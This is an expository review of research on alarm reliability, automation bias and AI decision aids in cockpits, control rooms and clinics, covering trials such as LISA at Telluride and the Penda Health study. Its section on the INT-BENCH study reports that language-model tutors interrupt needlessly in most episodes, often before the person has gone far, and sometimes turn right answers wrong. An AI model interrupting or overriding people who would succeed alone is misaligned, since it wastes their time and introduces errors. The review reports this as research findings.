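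False alarms also hurt performance on the joystick task in the seconds before any alarm or fault. Tracking error averaged 243 in the group with false alarms, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect aid or none. The students were apparently watching the gauge even when the alarm was silent, although this aid never missed a fault. The group whose aid did miss faults had an average error of 182, which wasn't significantly different from that of the false-alarm group. Each group had only about eight students, so the experiment could detect only large differences.

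The false alarms didn't make the students ignore true ones. They agreed with 93 percent of the true alarms and 35 percent of the false ones, so they were evidently checking the gauge, which took attention away from the joystick. An earlier experiment with simulated drone flights, reported in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), measured where pilots looked. As Dixon and colleagues describe the result, frequent false alarms drew the pilots' eyes to the gauges, though the evidence was statistically weak.

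The results might have depended on the system making only one kind of error, which is unusual. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler therefore gave 60 students cues with both kinds of error. The students searched blurred images for the digit 3 after seeing a red light for "threat" or a green light for "no threat". Reducing the accuracy of the green light from 95 to 75 percent had no detectable effect on compliance with the red one. But when the red light was right only 75 percent of the time, the students stopped relying on the green light as well, although it was still right 90 percent of the time.

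The asymmetry remained in this experiment even though false alarms and misses were equally visible, because a light appeared before every image and the students learned the right answer after every trial. The earlier explanation, that people notice false alarms more than misses, therefore doesn't account for this result. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing something more than a false alarm, so any loss of trust makes them start checking for themselves.

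Other experiments suggest that false alarms are not always worse than misses. Gérard and Manzey found that when the share of alarms that were correct fell from 90 to 70 percent, participants acted on alarms without checking about a quarter less often. Their trust in the alarm's silence without checking fell by the same amount when the share of silences that were correct dropped only from 98 to 93 percent. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots watching for air traffic conflicts did better with four false alarms for every miss than with equal numbers of each.

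Schuler combined 22 studies and found that unchecked compliance rose by roughly 7 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share of correct alarms. Reliance rose slightly faster, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People seemed to switch from checking alarms to following them blindly when about 70 percent were correct. That estimate is shaky because only three of the articles recorded how often people checked alarms.

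### When an aid is worse than none

The usual estimate of how reliable an aid must be comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon. They compared people's performance with and without an aid, using 35 data points from 20 studies. People performed about as well with the aid as without it when it was right 70 percent of the time, and worse with it when it was right less often.

The figure is a rough average. The aid's reliability explained 41 percent of the variation in the results, and the rest came from other influences, such as the difficulty of the task. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at about 75 percent and notes that people may keep using an aid that falls below it. In the gauge experiment, two aids that were both 60 percent reliable had noticeably different effects.

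Overall reliability is also a poor measure of an alarm when faults are rare. If 1 decision in 1,000 is poor, an alarm that never sounds is right 99.9 percent of the time. The detector in the earlier example is right 99 percent of the time, far above the 70 percent threshold, although most of its alerts are false. That threshold comes from laboratory tasks in which half the trials may contain a fault, so it is weak evidence in favour of a cockpit alert, where faults are much rarer.

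A recent study of drivers suggests that 70 percent reliability isn't always enough, even in the laboratory. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed dashcam videos to young licensed drivers and played beeps to warn them of hazards. In the first experiment, with 46 drivers, every video contained a hazard, and in the block with warnings a fifth of the hazards came without a beep. A beep half a second before the hazard began made drivers about 400 milliseconds faster at locating it, but accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points. A beep a tenth of a second after the hazard began also helped.

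In the second experiment, with 48 new drivers, only half the videos contained a hazard, so beeps could be false alarms. The beeps were correct 80 percent of the time in one group and 50 percent in the other. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately than without beeps, and the data favoured "no effect" by at least 12 to 1.

False alarms may not be the only cause of this difference. Hazards were also less frequent in the second experiment, and drivers were already locating them correctly 93 percent of the time, which left little room for improvement. Song and Wolfe cite simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with a warning system even though more than 20 percent of its warnings were false. They also point out that in some studies that found drivers tolerant of false alarms, drivers heard eight or fewer per session, while drivers in their own study heard at least 20.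 The number of false alarms a person has heard may therefore matter as well as the percentage of alarms that are false.

A good aid usually helps, but less than it could. In the blurred-digit experiment, the better lights had a d′ of 3.03 alone, but the students using them reached only 2.39 in their last block. The students would have done better by obeying the lights without looking at the images. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* notes that most studies find the same tendency. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people working with an aid whose d′ was 3 combined its judgements with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs.

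### Following the machine into error

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied the opposite failure, relying too much on an aid, in a simulated flight task. Some volunteers had an aid that monitored the instruments and was very reliable, but not perfect. These volunteers made *errors of omission*, failing to respond to a problem because the aid hadn't reported it, and *errors of commission*, following the aid's advice when other evidence contradicted it. They made both errors even though the instruments in front of them were completely reliable, and they did worse at monitoring than volunteers who had no aid.

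Professional pilots made errors of commission too. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, every pilot who received a false alert calling for an engine shutdown shut the engine down. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would respond to such an alert by reducing the engine to idle, not shutting it down. Designers therefore can't learn how crews will respond to an alert just by asking them.

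The two errors probably need different remedies. Later experiments found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A trained pilot who receives a suspicious instruction can remember to check it, but nothing prompts a check when the aid fails to report a problem. Teams were also no better than individuals at noticing problems the aid had missed.

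Experience with a reliable aid makes its first failure especially dangerous. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tested such failures experimentally in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. After a run of correct advice, the aid either gave wrong advice, to test whether people still questioned it, or gave none, to test whether they were still watching for themselves.

These findings seem to contradict the many experiments in which people trust good aids too little. The difference may depend partly on whether the person has already formed an opinion. People who have judged the evidence tend to defend their judgement, while people who have left the monitoring to the machine have no judgement of their own to compare with its advice or with the absence of an alarm.

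Research on cancer screening is consistent with this. Volunteers searching simulated mammograms found more cancers when the computer marked the right place, but they relied too heavily on its marks and missed cancers outside them. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared ways of presenting the marks. Volunteers missed 21 percent of cancers when they searched the image before seeing the marks, and 32 percent when they could choose whether to call up the marks. Searching first did not increase false alarms. These results come from separate experiments, so they are weaker evidence than a direct test. In a cockpit, searching first would often use up the seconds that an early alert was meant to save.

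### Telling right advice from wrong

Telling operators to trust the machine more will reduce under-response but increase over-response. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) models the problem as signal detection, where the person has to distinguish correct advice (the "signal") from wrong advice.

As before, the person alone is right with probability h and the advice with probability q. When the two disagree, the person accepts correct advice with probability r and wrong advice with probability w. The model assumes that people keep their answer when the machine agrees with it, and that the person's errors and the machine's are independent. Rearranging its formula for accuracy gives

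gain from advice = (1 − h) × q × r − h × (1 − q) × w

The first term, multiplied out, is the share of decisions in which advice corrects an error, and the second is the share in which it turns a right answer into a wrong one.

The estimates of r and w came from ten data sets, with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, identifying lesions in colonoscopy videos, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. People mostly kept their own answers, whether or not the opposing advice was right. They adopted correct opposing advice 34 percent of the time (r = 0.34) and wrong opposing advice 20 percent of the time (w = 0.20). Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.4, which means people discriminated poorly between right and wrong advice.

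With these averages, advice from a machine that is right 80 percent of the time helps a person who is right 70 percent of the time. The gain is 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.34 − 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.20, or about 5 percentage points. The same machine makes a person who is right 95 percent of the time about 2 points worse, because there are few errors to correct and many right answers to overturn. Trained operators are usually right, so a machine that monitors them must be extremely accurate, alert them only when its evidence is strong, or give them some way to recognise its mistakes.

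Across 16 versions of the tasks in which the AI explained its advice, Berger and colleagues found no clear overall improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

One proposal is to keep the two judgements independent. The person and the AI decide separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. In all ten data sets, this was more accurate than giving people the advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The tie-breaker sided with the AI in 71 percent of the cases where the AI was right, about twice the rate at which advised people changed their minds. The tie-breaker was worse at rejecting wrong AI judgements and rejected only 47 percent of them, but wrong judgements were less common.

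The model correctly predicted which method would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons, but the researchers estimated its inputs from the same data, which makes this a weaker test of the model. They also simulated the tie-breaking by combining answers that people had already given, rather than running it live. A second pilot on an airliner wouldn't be an independent tie-breaker, because both pilots hear the same alarm and each other's reactions. Between 22 and 49 percent of cases needed a tie-breaker, which would be impractical for decisions that crews must make within seconds.

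### Alarms that people don't hear

All of this assumes that the operator has perceived the alert. *Inattentional deafness* is the failure to notice a clearly audible sound while attending to something else. Frédéric Dehais and colleagues demonstrated it in a flight simulator, where a landing-gear alarm sounded as pilots flew an approach made difficult by windshear, a sudden change in the wind. A considerable share of the pilots neither acted on the alarm nor later reported hearing it.

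An observer can't easily tell a pilot who hasn't heard an alarm from one who has decided to ignore it. The probability that an operator acts on an alert is the probability of noticing it multiplied by the probability of complying once they have noticed. If a busy pilot notices 60 percent of alerts and complies with 90 percent of those, the pilot acts on 54 percent of all alerts. Even if the pilot trusted the alarm completely and complied with every alert they noticed, this would rise only to 60 percent. Reducing false alarms therefore won't help a pilot who doesn't notice the alert, and making the alarm more noticeable won't persuade one who thinks it is false.

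### Frequent alarms in the laboratory and rare ones at work

In the gauge experiment, each student whose aid was prone to false alarms heard 72 alarms in about 40 minutes of testing, 32 of them false. A pilot may go years without hearing a genuine terrain warning. The experiments measure how people adapt to frequent alarms, which may be quite different from how they respond to the first one in a decade. A rare alarm could be more startling and more credible, or the pilot could have stopped expecting it and forgotten how to respond.

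Laboratory volunteers also learn from their errors much faster than operators do. In the gauge experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether the student had been right. A crew that goes around after an alert rarely finds out whether the landing would have been safe, so its opinion of the alert may depend on colleagues' stories and a few memorable false alarms. In a separate experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that an aid's errors affected people more strongly than its successes did. If that also holds over a career, one embarrassing false alarm could outweigh a long period in which the alert was correctly silent, but an hour-long experiment cannot test this.

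Even the longer experiments are short. Barg-Walkow and Rogers had people manage a simulated warehouse for two or four days with an aid that was right 75 percent of the time. Compliance and reliance both rose over that time, whether or not the researchers had described the aid's reliability accurately. This suggests that first impressions can fade, at least with plenty of practice. The stakes in the laboratory were also much lower than in a cockpit. The students in the gauge experiment earned 9 dollars an hour plus a bonus, and they lost part of the bonus when they missed a fault.

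### Remedies

An alert can show how likely it is to be right. Sorkin and colleagues compared an on-off alarm with one that had four levels of likelihood. Six students completed about 8,000 trials, and the graded alarm helped only when their joystick task was difficult. This result is encouraging for cockpits, but the sample was very small. In a later radar task, Fletcher and colleagues found that a graded visual alarm changed where people looked and how readily they reported a target, but did not make them better at telling targets from other objects.

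How well operators use an aid seems to depend on which reliability figures they are given. People using an aid to identify friendly and enemy soldiers relied on it more appropriately when Wang and colleagues told them how often its alerts were correct. Bagheri and Jamieson instead told people how often their aid detected faults and how often it correctly stayed silent, and performance didn't improve. These figures are hard to use because the operator has to combine them with the base rate to work out how likely an alert is to be true. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 physicians a similar problem about medical tests, and the physicians got the right answer in 10 percent of cases from probabilities and in 46 percent from counts of patients. "Nine of the last 100 alerts were correct" is probably easier to use than a hit rate of 99 percent, but a pilot who reads it may well ignore the next alert.

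Telling people how accurate an aid is can also lead them to raise more false alarms. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* reports this effect in simulated cancer screening with nearly 600 volunteers. The effect was small to moderate when the computer was right 33 or 66 percent of the time (d, the difference measured in standard deviations, was 0.32 and 0.45) and absent when it was right 83 percent of the time. Schuler found a modest benefit in a joystick task, where people given information about how likely the aid was to be right adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than people without it.

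Changing the form of an alert can also help an operator who hasn't noticed it. A visual signal may reach a pilot who doesn't notice sounds, and it can show where the danger is. In earlier research that Song and Wolfe describe, a visual cue pointing to a road hazard helped people locate it faster even when only half the cues were right. But a more specific alert can do more harm when it is wrong. Cues pointing to the wrong place drastically reduced people's accuracy, a greater harm than Song and Wolfe's beeps caused.

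Dehais and colleagues tried a more drastic method with people operating a ground robot. When an operator was too absorbed in one display to notice a conflict with the automation, the system briefly replaced that display with a short message. This helped operators notice the problem and change their plan. On an aircraft, the designer would have to be sure that the pilot could briefly do without the display. A pilot staring at the airspeed during a windshear landing may be neglecting the landing gear, but still needs the airspeed to keep the aircraft flying.

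## Trials of AI assistants that volunteer warnings and corrections

The aids in the laboratory experiments gave simple signals, and the experimenters set their error rates in advance. An AI assistant can draw on instruments, manuals and accident reports, and it can put its warning into words. Trials of such assistants with trained people under time pressure have mostly involved a few dozen participants, which is enough to detect large effects but not rare failures.

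### Two take-offs from Telluride

In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant called LISA (Lightweight Interaction and Storytelling Archive) with 23 volunteer pilots in a desktop flight simulator. LISA compares the aircraft's current state with past accidents and warns the pilot without being asked.

LISA receives only readings the pilot can also see, such as airspeed, bank angle and engine speed. It applies fixed rules and machine learning to reports of accidents and near-accidents, then displays a short alert and speaks it aloud. The control group had Claude 3 Opus, a language model from 2024, connected to a searchable library of aircraft manuals, runway information and instructional videos. The model responded only to typed or spoken questions. The pilots knew they were testing one of two AI systems, but not which one.

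Both scenarios recreated the conditions of real accidents. The pilots had to fly a fully loaded Beech G36, a single-engine light aircraft, out of the mountain airport at Telluride, Colorado. The temperature was 39°C, which made the air as thin as it would normally be at about 14,000 feet, so the aircraft could barely climb. The pilots had unlimited time to plan.

In the first scenario, the engine had lost some power before take-off. The only sign was an engine speed of 2,500 revolutions a minute instead of the usual 2,650 to 2,700. To pass, the pilot had to reject the take-off. Every pilot in the control group took off, lost control and hit the ground at more than 100 miles an hour. In the LISA group, 80 percent passed.

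The second scenario followed immediately, with a working engine but several opportunities for error. Runway 27 was safer even though the wind favoured runway 09, because runway 09 slopes uphill towards obstacles and a closed canyon. The flaps had to be up, contrary to what most pilots learn in training aircraft, and the instruction was in a 419-page handbook. Once airborne, the pilot had to resist pulling back on the controls when the climb faltered, because that would lose speed and could stall the aircraft. All of the LISA group reached 14,500 feet within the two attempts allowed, compared with 36 percent of the control group.

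Arnold and colleagues allowed a second attempt because a desktop simulator gives none of the physical sensations of flight. That is fair to the pilots, but it means the 100 percent may include some who crashed once. In a real aircraft, they would have had only one attempt.

### Who was counted

Arnold and colleagues give the size of the control group, 11, but not of the LISA group. Subtracting 11 from the total leaves 12 pilots, but 80 percent of 12 is 9.6, which is not a whole number of pilots. The most likely explanation is that they reported only pilots who agreed to fly. If two of the 12 declined, 8 of the remaining 10 passed the first scenario.

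The missing number doesn't invalidate the main comparison. If the true figures are 8 of 10 and 0 of 11, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand trials. Leaving out the pilots who declined to fly is a bigger problem, because the correct response to the first scenario was to stay on the ground. Arnold and colleagues call refusing to fly a "natural and safe choice". The comparison therefore excludes pilots who made a good decision without help by considering the heat and the weight and refusing to go.

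### What LISA had that the language model lacked

Arnold and colleagues conclude that a good cockpit assistant is succinct, accurate and timely, and that it should speak up without being asked. Their experiment can't separate the effects of these qualities, because the two assistants differed in all of them.

The two assistants also received different information. LISA had the engine speed, while the control model had instructions naming the aircraft and the two airports, and the paper describes no live flight data going to it. A pilot who hadn't noticed the low engine speed had no reason to ask about it, and a model without that reading couldn't have warned of it. To test whether it matters that messages are unprompted, the researchers would have needed to give both groups the same messages, unprompted in one and on request in the other.

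In the second scenario, nine of the 11 pilots in the control group never consulted their assistant, which Arnold and colleagues attribute to frustration and lost trust. The second scenario therefore largely compares LISA with no assistant. That comparison is useful, but it provides little evidence about whether unprompted warnings work better than answers to questions.

A third group with an ordinary alarm would also have helped. In the first scenario, an alarm set to sound if the engine turned below 2,650 revolutions a minute at full throttle on the runway would have caught the fault. Without such a group, the experiment can't show that searching an archive of accidents adds anything to a preset limit. Arnold and colleagues accept that the solutions are "trivial if presented with the right information". The same might be true of many real accidents, in which case simple alerts are more useful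 than their age suggests.

The test also suited LISA because the scenarios came from accident reports, which LISA uses for its reasoning. In one pilot's second flight, LISA's first message was a warning about runway 09. Nothing in the paper indicates that the researchers removed the two original accidents from the archive before the test. Testing whether LISA can recognise an unfamiliar accident would require accidents it had never processed.

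LISA's developers also have a commercial interest in it. Scientia's *Artificial Intelligence in the Cockpit* (2025), a profile of the lead developer Paul Robertson, reports that his team is turning LISA into a line of "First Officer" products. It also says that some pilots at first distrusted or ignored LISA's warnings. One pilot in the trial deliberately ignored its advice and then blamed it for failing to prevent the accidents. Such a large effect is still encouraging, given that pilots were free to disregard the alerts. Independent researchers should repeat the trial with ordinary flights mixed in.

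### Advice that is sometimes wrong

In the second scenario, the two control pilots who consulted the language model asked about the flaps, and both crashed. The model had recommended a partial setting, which improves take-off performance in most training aircraft but reduced it in the G36 under these conditions.

Seven of the control group's 11 pilots crashed, but five of those had never asked the AI for advice, so its wrong answer can't explain most of the failures. The other two might have crashed anyway. The episode is worrying because the pilots who asked already suspected that partial flaps were right. The AI's answer removed their doubt, and with it their reason to open the handbook. Berger and colleagues, whose model of advice is described in the section on laboratory experiments, assume that agreement between person and machine changes nothing, but here it probably did harm by stopping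 a pilot from checking.

Language models have improved a great deal since Claude 3 Opus, but they still make this kind of error. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests language-model agents on aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit and judges them against each aircraft's handbook. It identifies two problems for future work. The agents leave out steps on some runs, and, as with the flap advice, they depart from the correct procedure when general knowledge conflicts with the particular aircraft's requirements.

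The best trial of how experts handle a fallible assistant comes from medicine. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children, based on past patients. In each case, the clinicians heard a spoken report lasting about a minute and a half and had to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. A countdown clock gave them 30 seconds after the report ended.

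In three cases the participants had no assistance. In another three, a display collected the findings during the report and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the other six, the same display also recommended for or against each treatment once the report was over. The researchers scripted the recommendations so that each participant received nine correct and three wrong ones. They warned participants that the system could make mistakes, but didn't say how often.

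The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the recommendations as with no support (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). Displaying the findings alone didn't significantly improve the odds. But the difference between the two displays wasn't significant either, so the trial doesn't establish that the recommendations caused the improvement.

The counts of changed answers give some reason for doubt. They cover cases in which the recommendation contradicted an answer the participant had already given.

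| Recommendation and existing answer | Participant switched | Participant kept the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation, wrong answer | 15 | 51 |
| Wrong recommendation, correct answer | 2 | 29 |

The clinicians accepted 23 percent of the correct contradictions and 6 percent of the wrong ones, compared with 34 and 20 percent in the data Berger and colleagues collected. The clinicians were stubborn but seem to have been better at rejecting bad advice, although 31 cases are too few to be sure.

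These switches corrected 15 wrong answers and introduced 2 errors in 408 decisions, a net gain of about 3 percentage points. The total improvement was larger, from about 56 percent correct without support to 64 to 68 percent with recommendations, depending on when participants settled on an answer. Some of the remaining improvement may come from participants who hadn't answered yet when the recommendation appeared.

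But even the answers that participants settled *before* the recommendation appeared were 64 percent correct, compared with 55 percent for equally early answers with the findings-only display, although the two displays worked the same way up to that moment. Part of this gap comes from the counting method, since anyone who corrected an answer after seeing the recommendation moved into the later group. The rest could be chance or differences between the cases. Either way, the direct effect of the recommendations was probably smaller than the odds ratio suggests.

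Eighteen participants said they had considered the advice, and twelve said they had ignored it. An emergency physician found a conflicting recommendation useful even if it was wrong, because it made the physician stop and think. A surgeon called the same experience "discomfiting". A surgical resident expected to be more afraid to contradict the machine in a real emergency without knowing how accurate it was.

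### Advice that comes too late

In the trauma trial, the recommendation appeared only at the end of the spoken report, when the system had all the information. By then many clinicians had already decided. They gave about half of their first answers after hearing the ambulance report and the vital signs, before anyone had described the injuries. In about a third of the decisions with recommendations (134 of 408), they had answered and moved on to the next patient before the recommendation appeared.

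This is the stopping problem from the ridge example, but here the designer has to estimate how long the operator will remain undecided as well as how much time the danger leaves for a recovery. Mastrianni and colleagues expect earlier recommendations to influence a team's actions more but to be less accurate. Once a team has started preparing a transfusion, the machine has to get several people to abandon a plan they are already carrying out, which is harder than helping them choose one.

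Another way to save time is to make information easier to find. Researchers at Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School built an iPad assistant that searches checklists and manuals and returns guidance within seconds. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier language-model adviser from the same laboratory, designed to give pilots precise information for their situation in an emergency. *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026) reports that the team behind the iPad assistant staged rare and cascading failures in a moving simulator at Stanford because they were too dangerous to attempt in the air. Twenty-four pilots from the school then flew two scenarios in a Learjet 25, once without the assistant and once with it.

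The team wanted to measure pilots' workload, decision-making and ability to diagnose ambiguous failures. In January 2026, Beach and FlightGlobal reported that the researchers were still analysing the results and planned to publish them in a paper. So far the trial shows that pilots can use such a tool in a real jet, but it is unknown whether the tool improves their decisions.

This design can speed up a diagnosis, but even with good results it wouldn't help a pilot who has noticed nothing, because the search begins when a pilot spots something wrong, such as a warning light. The control pilots at Telluride had an assistant of the same general type, and in the first scenario none of them recognised that the engine was weak. The Stanford team has since built a version that talks to pilots and can process images, which might let it warn them unprompted.

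### A control room with and without AI support

An assistant can make people faster without improving the final result. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. Participants handled three failures, such as a loss of pressure in the methanol tank, in separate sessions of 15 to 18 minutes. One group had written procedures on the screen, and the other had the same procedures plus a box of AI suggestions.

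The suggestion box could show the cause of a failure before the alarm sounded, list the steps to take and give an exact setting for a valve or pump. The setting came from two models. A probability network built from expert knowledge produced a safe range, and a model trained by trial and error on the simulated plant (deep reinforcement learning) produced a single number. If the number fell outside the range, the operator saw only the range. This simple check guards against an opaque model's occasional badly wrong answer, and a similar check on the flap setting might have helped at Telluride.

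The group with AI support reacted sooner, recovered the plant faster, set off fewer alarms, followed the prescribed settings more accurately and reported a lighter workload. But the two groups recovered the plant about equally often, and the consequences were similarly serious. The AI group scored lower on situational awareness, an operator's understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. The paper's abstract nevertheless claims the support increased it.

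The AI group also scored lower on "overall performance". The paper defines this measure once by recovery time and once by how correctly participants stabilised the plant. The AI group recovered faster, so it should have scored higher by the first definition. The published comparison uses rescaled averages, which makes it hard to tell how large any of these differences were. The two groups, of 23 and 25, also total 48 participants, but the paper reports 47.

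One plausible explanation for these findings is that participants with AI support may have followed the suggestions without understanding the plant. Eye-tracking showed that they looked mostly at the suggestions and less at the procedures. Someone who follows a correct instruction can act quickly without that understanding, but will struggle when the instructions are no longer enough. In the third scenario, a second critical alarm arrived on top of the first, the kind of overload the designers had intended the system for. The AI group had difficulty recovering the plant and following the suggested values precisely.

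Within the AI group, though, participants who followed the suggestions more closely tended to have better situational awareness. This correlation may mean that the dependence is less harmful than the comparison between groups suggests, but it would also appear if more capable participants were better at both following the suggestions and maintaining awareness.

Abbas and colleagues also propose adding a hidden Markov model that uses the plant data, the alarms and the operator's actions to predict whether the operator will fail. The system could then choose between leaving the operator in control and asking permission to automate part of the recovery. This is much closer to the calculation in the earlier sections because the system would base its choice on what this operator is likely to do next.

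### Air-Guardian and the pilot's gaze

An assistant can also correct the pilot by moving the controls. MIT News' *AI copilot enhances human precision for safer aviation* describes Air-Guardian, a system that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented in 2023. An eye-tracker records where the pilot is looking. A neural network processes images of the same scene, and a second algorithm maps which parts of each image most affect the network's output. The pilot steers if this map matches the pilot's gaze, but control shifts towards the computer if they differ because the pilot is distracted or has missed something.

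The idea could give earlier warnings than projecting a flight path, because a pilot's attention can drift before the aircraft goes off course. But it relies heavily on the network attending to the right things, because a mismatch doesn't show whether the pilot or the network is wrong. A pilot who looks away from the region the network focuses on may have seen another aircraft. Even when both attend to the same part of the scene, they may make the same wrong choice.

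In field tests, the pilot and the computer navigated to a target point using the same images. The system reduced the measured risk and raised the rate of reaching the target. The researchers judged success by path length and a running total of rewards, a score engineers use to train such networks. These measures are reasonable for a navigation task, but they don't measure how often the computer took control from a pilot who was doing well.

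Feedback on the tests included a suggestion to add an indicator, such as a bar, to show when the computer takes control. The indicator matters because a pilot who doesn't know that the computer is steering may steer against it or wrongly believe that their own inputs are producing the result.

### How often assistants speak when nothing is wrong

Both LISA scenarios contained a trap, so the pilot always needed a warning. An assistant that told every pilot to reject every take-off would have scored 100 percent in the first scenario, better than LISA did. The trial measured how well warnings work when something is wrong, but not how often LISA would interrupt a good pilot in a sound aircraft. Adding a few ordinary flights would reveal unnecessary interruptions only if they were very frequent. If LISA wrongly stopped 1 take-off in 100, a trial with 23 pilots each flying one normal departure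 would most likely miss the problem.

Large samples are easier to obtain in medicine. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, built an assistant called AI Consult that reviews a clinician's decisions at key points in a visit and activates only when there might be an error. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports a study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians with the assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. These reductions are relative, so if clinicians without the assistant had made diagnostic errors in 20 visits out of 100, those with it would have made them in about 17.

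OpenAI supplied the language model, so it has an interest in the result. The study also took place in primary care, where a clinician can usually take a minute to read a comment and reject it. It is still the best evidence from real work that an assistant can reduce errors while staying silent by default. OpenAI attributes the result partly to Penda's efforts to explain to clinicians why and how to use the tool, and an airline would probably have to make a similar effort.

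A language model behaves quite differently when it decides for itself when to interrupt. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, July 2026) introduced INT-BENCH, a test of when models interrupt someone who is solving a problem. The setting is tutoring, and the student is simulated by a small language model. The student first solves a problem alone, writing out its reasoning. A second model, the teacher, then receives that reasoning 50 characters at a time, and after each piece it either waits or interrupts with a message. It can interrupt only once, after which the student continues with the message in view.

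Unlike flight records, this design lets the researchers know whether the student would have succeeded without help, so they can count needless interventions exactly.

Across 1,500 problems in mathematics, program debugging and brain teasers, four teacher models intervened in 90 percent of episodes, on average after 18 percent of the student's reasoning. Of these interventions, 25.5 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5.4 percent turned a right answer into a wrong one. Without help, the student was right 43 percent of the time. GPT-5.2, one of the teachers, intervened on 98 percent of the problems that the student would have solved alone. Telling the models to intervene only if truly necessary made little difference.

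Fifty people also played the teacher, on 30 of the brain teasers. Half of the people worked under the same conditions as the models. They intervened in 74 percent of episodes, compared with 94 percent for the models on the same teasers, and they typically waited until three-quarters of the reasoning had appeared. On teasers that the student would have solved unaided, the models intervened 72 percent of the time and people 37 percent. The student would have solved only six of the 30 teasers unaided, so the 37 percent figure comes from roughly 30 episodes.

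People also intervened for reasons other than correcting the student. In a version where teachers saw the whole solution first, a third of their interventions on solved teasers praised or confirmed the answer, which the models never did. The models gave away the whole solution in 14 percent of their interventions, compared with 5 percent for people. That is a fault in a tutor, but it would suit a pilot at 500 feet, who has no time to work from a hint.

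When the models were given the student's full reasoning and told whether the answer was right, they became much more restrained. They intervened in 54 percent of episodes, and in under 3 percent of those in which the student was right. Harmful interventions fell from 5.4 to 1.2 percent. So the models can hold back when told that the person will succeed, but no cockpit assistant will get that information in advance. Without it, the models lack a good forecast of whether the person will succeed, which is the quantity Vᴴ that the chess study had to estimate from millions of games.

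The consequences would be worse with a skilled operator. If the teachers intervened about equally often on right and wrong answers, they corrected roughly 45 percent of the student's wrong answers and turned roughly 13 percent of the right ones wrong. At those rates, a person who is right 95 percent of the time would have about 2 errors corrected and about 12 new ones introduced in every 100 decisions. A trained pilot should be much harder to talk out of a correct decision than a small language model, so the number of new errors would probably be lower. But each interruption would still take up the pilot's time, and almost all of them would be needless.

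## Warning and automatic recovery systems in service

Designers of the warnings already fitted to airliners try to choose limits that a crew would rarely cross on purpose. The warnings involve almost no inference about what the crew are thinking. This approach works better for some hazards than for others. Decades of service have produced far more records than any laboratory could, but they are much harder to interpret than laboratory results.

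### Take-off configuration

An airliner that begins its take-off with the flaps retracted may be unable to climb. The take-off configuration warning sounds a horn if the crew push the thrust levers forward on the ground when the flaps are not set for take-off, the speedbrakes are out or the trim is outside its safe range. Often a voice also names the fault. US rules require the warning to start automatically early in the take-off roll and to continue until the crew correct the setting or abandon the take-off. Boeing 707s had a version of this warning by 1968.

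Attempting to take off in a forbidden configuration is among the easiest poor decisions to detect. The error is usually a lapse, the position of the thrust levers shows that the crew intend to take off, and no crew has a good reason to do so in that configuration. Stopping at low speed also does little harm, so even a moderate probability of error would justify the alert.

The weak point of the takeoff configuration warning is that it infers the crew's intent to take off from the position of the thrust lever. A crew taxiing on one engine may push that lever far enough forward to set off the horn without meaning to take off. The warning can also fail without the crew knowing, and crews have crashed after taking off with the flaps up and no horn.

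### Terrain

The first ground proximity warning systems, which US airlines had to install in the mid-1970s, relied mainly on a radio altimeter that measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below. They gave a warning if the ground was rising towards the aircraft too quickly, or if the aircraft was descending too fast for its height, losing height after take-off, flying low without its wheels and flaps set for landing, or sinking well below the glide path.

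An altimeter that points straight down can't detect a cliff ahead. An aircraft could also fly into level ground without a warning if its wheels and flaps were down, because the system treated this as a landing. Enhanced systems, which the United States required on turbine-powered airliners by 2005, add the aircraft's position and a worldwide terrain database. They typically give a caution about a minute before a predicted impact and a "pull up" warning about half a minute before. The database also contains runways, so the system can allow an aircraft to be low near one without treating every low aircraft as landing.

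By a commonly quoted count, fatal crashes of large passenger aircraft into terrain fell from about 3.5 a year before these warnings to about 2 a year by the mid-1970s. Such crashes became rarer still after the enhanced systems arrived, even though traffic grew. The warnings very probably account for much of the decline, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much, because controllers' radar, navigation and crew training all improved over the same period. Chance also affects numbers this small. If crashes average two a year, about one year in seven will have none.

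The accident record also can't show how a system helped. The enhanced version displays a coloured map of nearby high ground, so some crews will turn away before any alert sounds. A fall in crashes would then be evidence that displaying information helps, but little evidence of whether pilots obey "pull up". Accident counts also exclude flights on which an alert made a crew abandon a safe approach.

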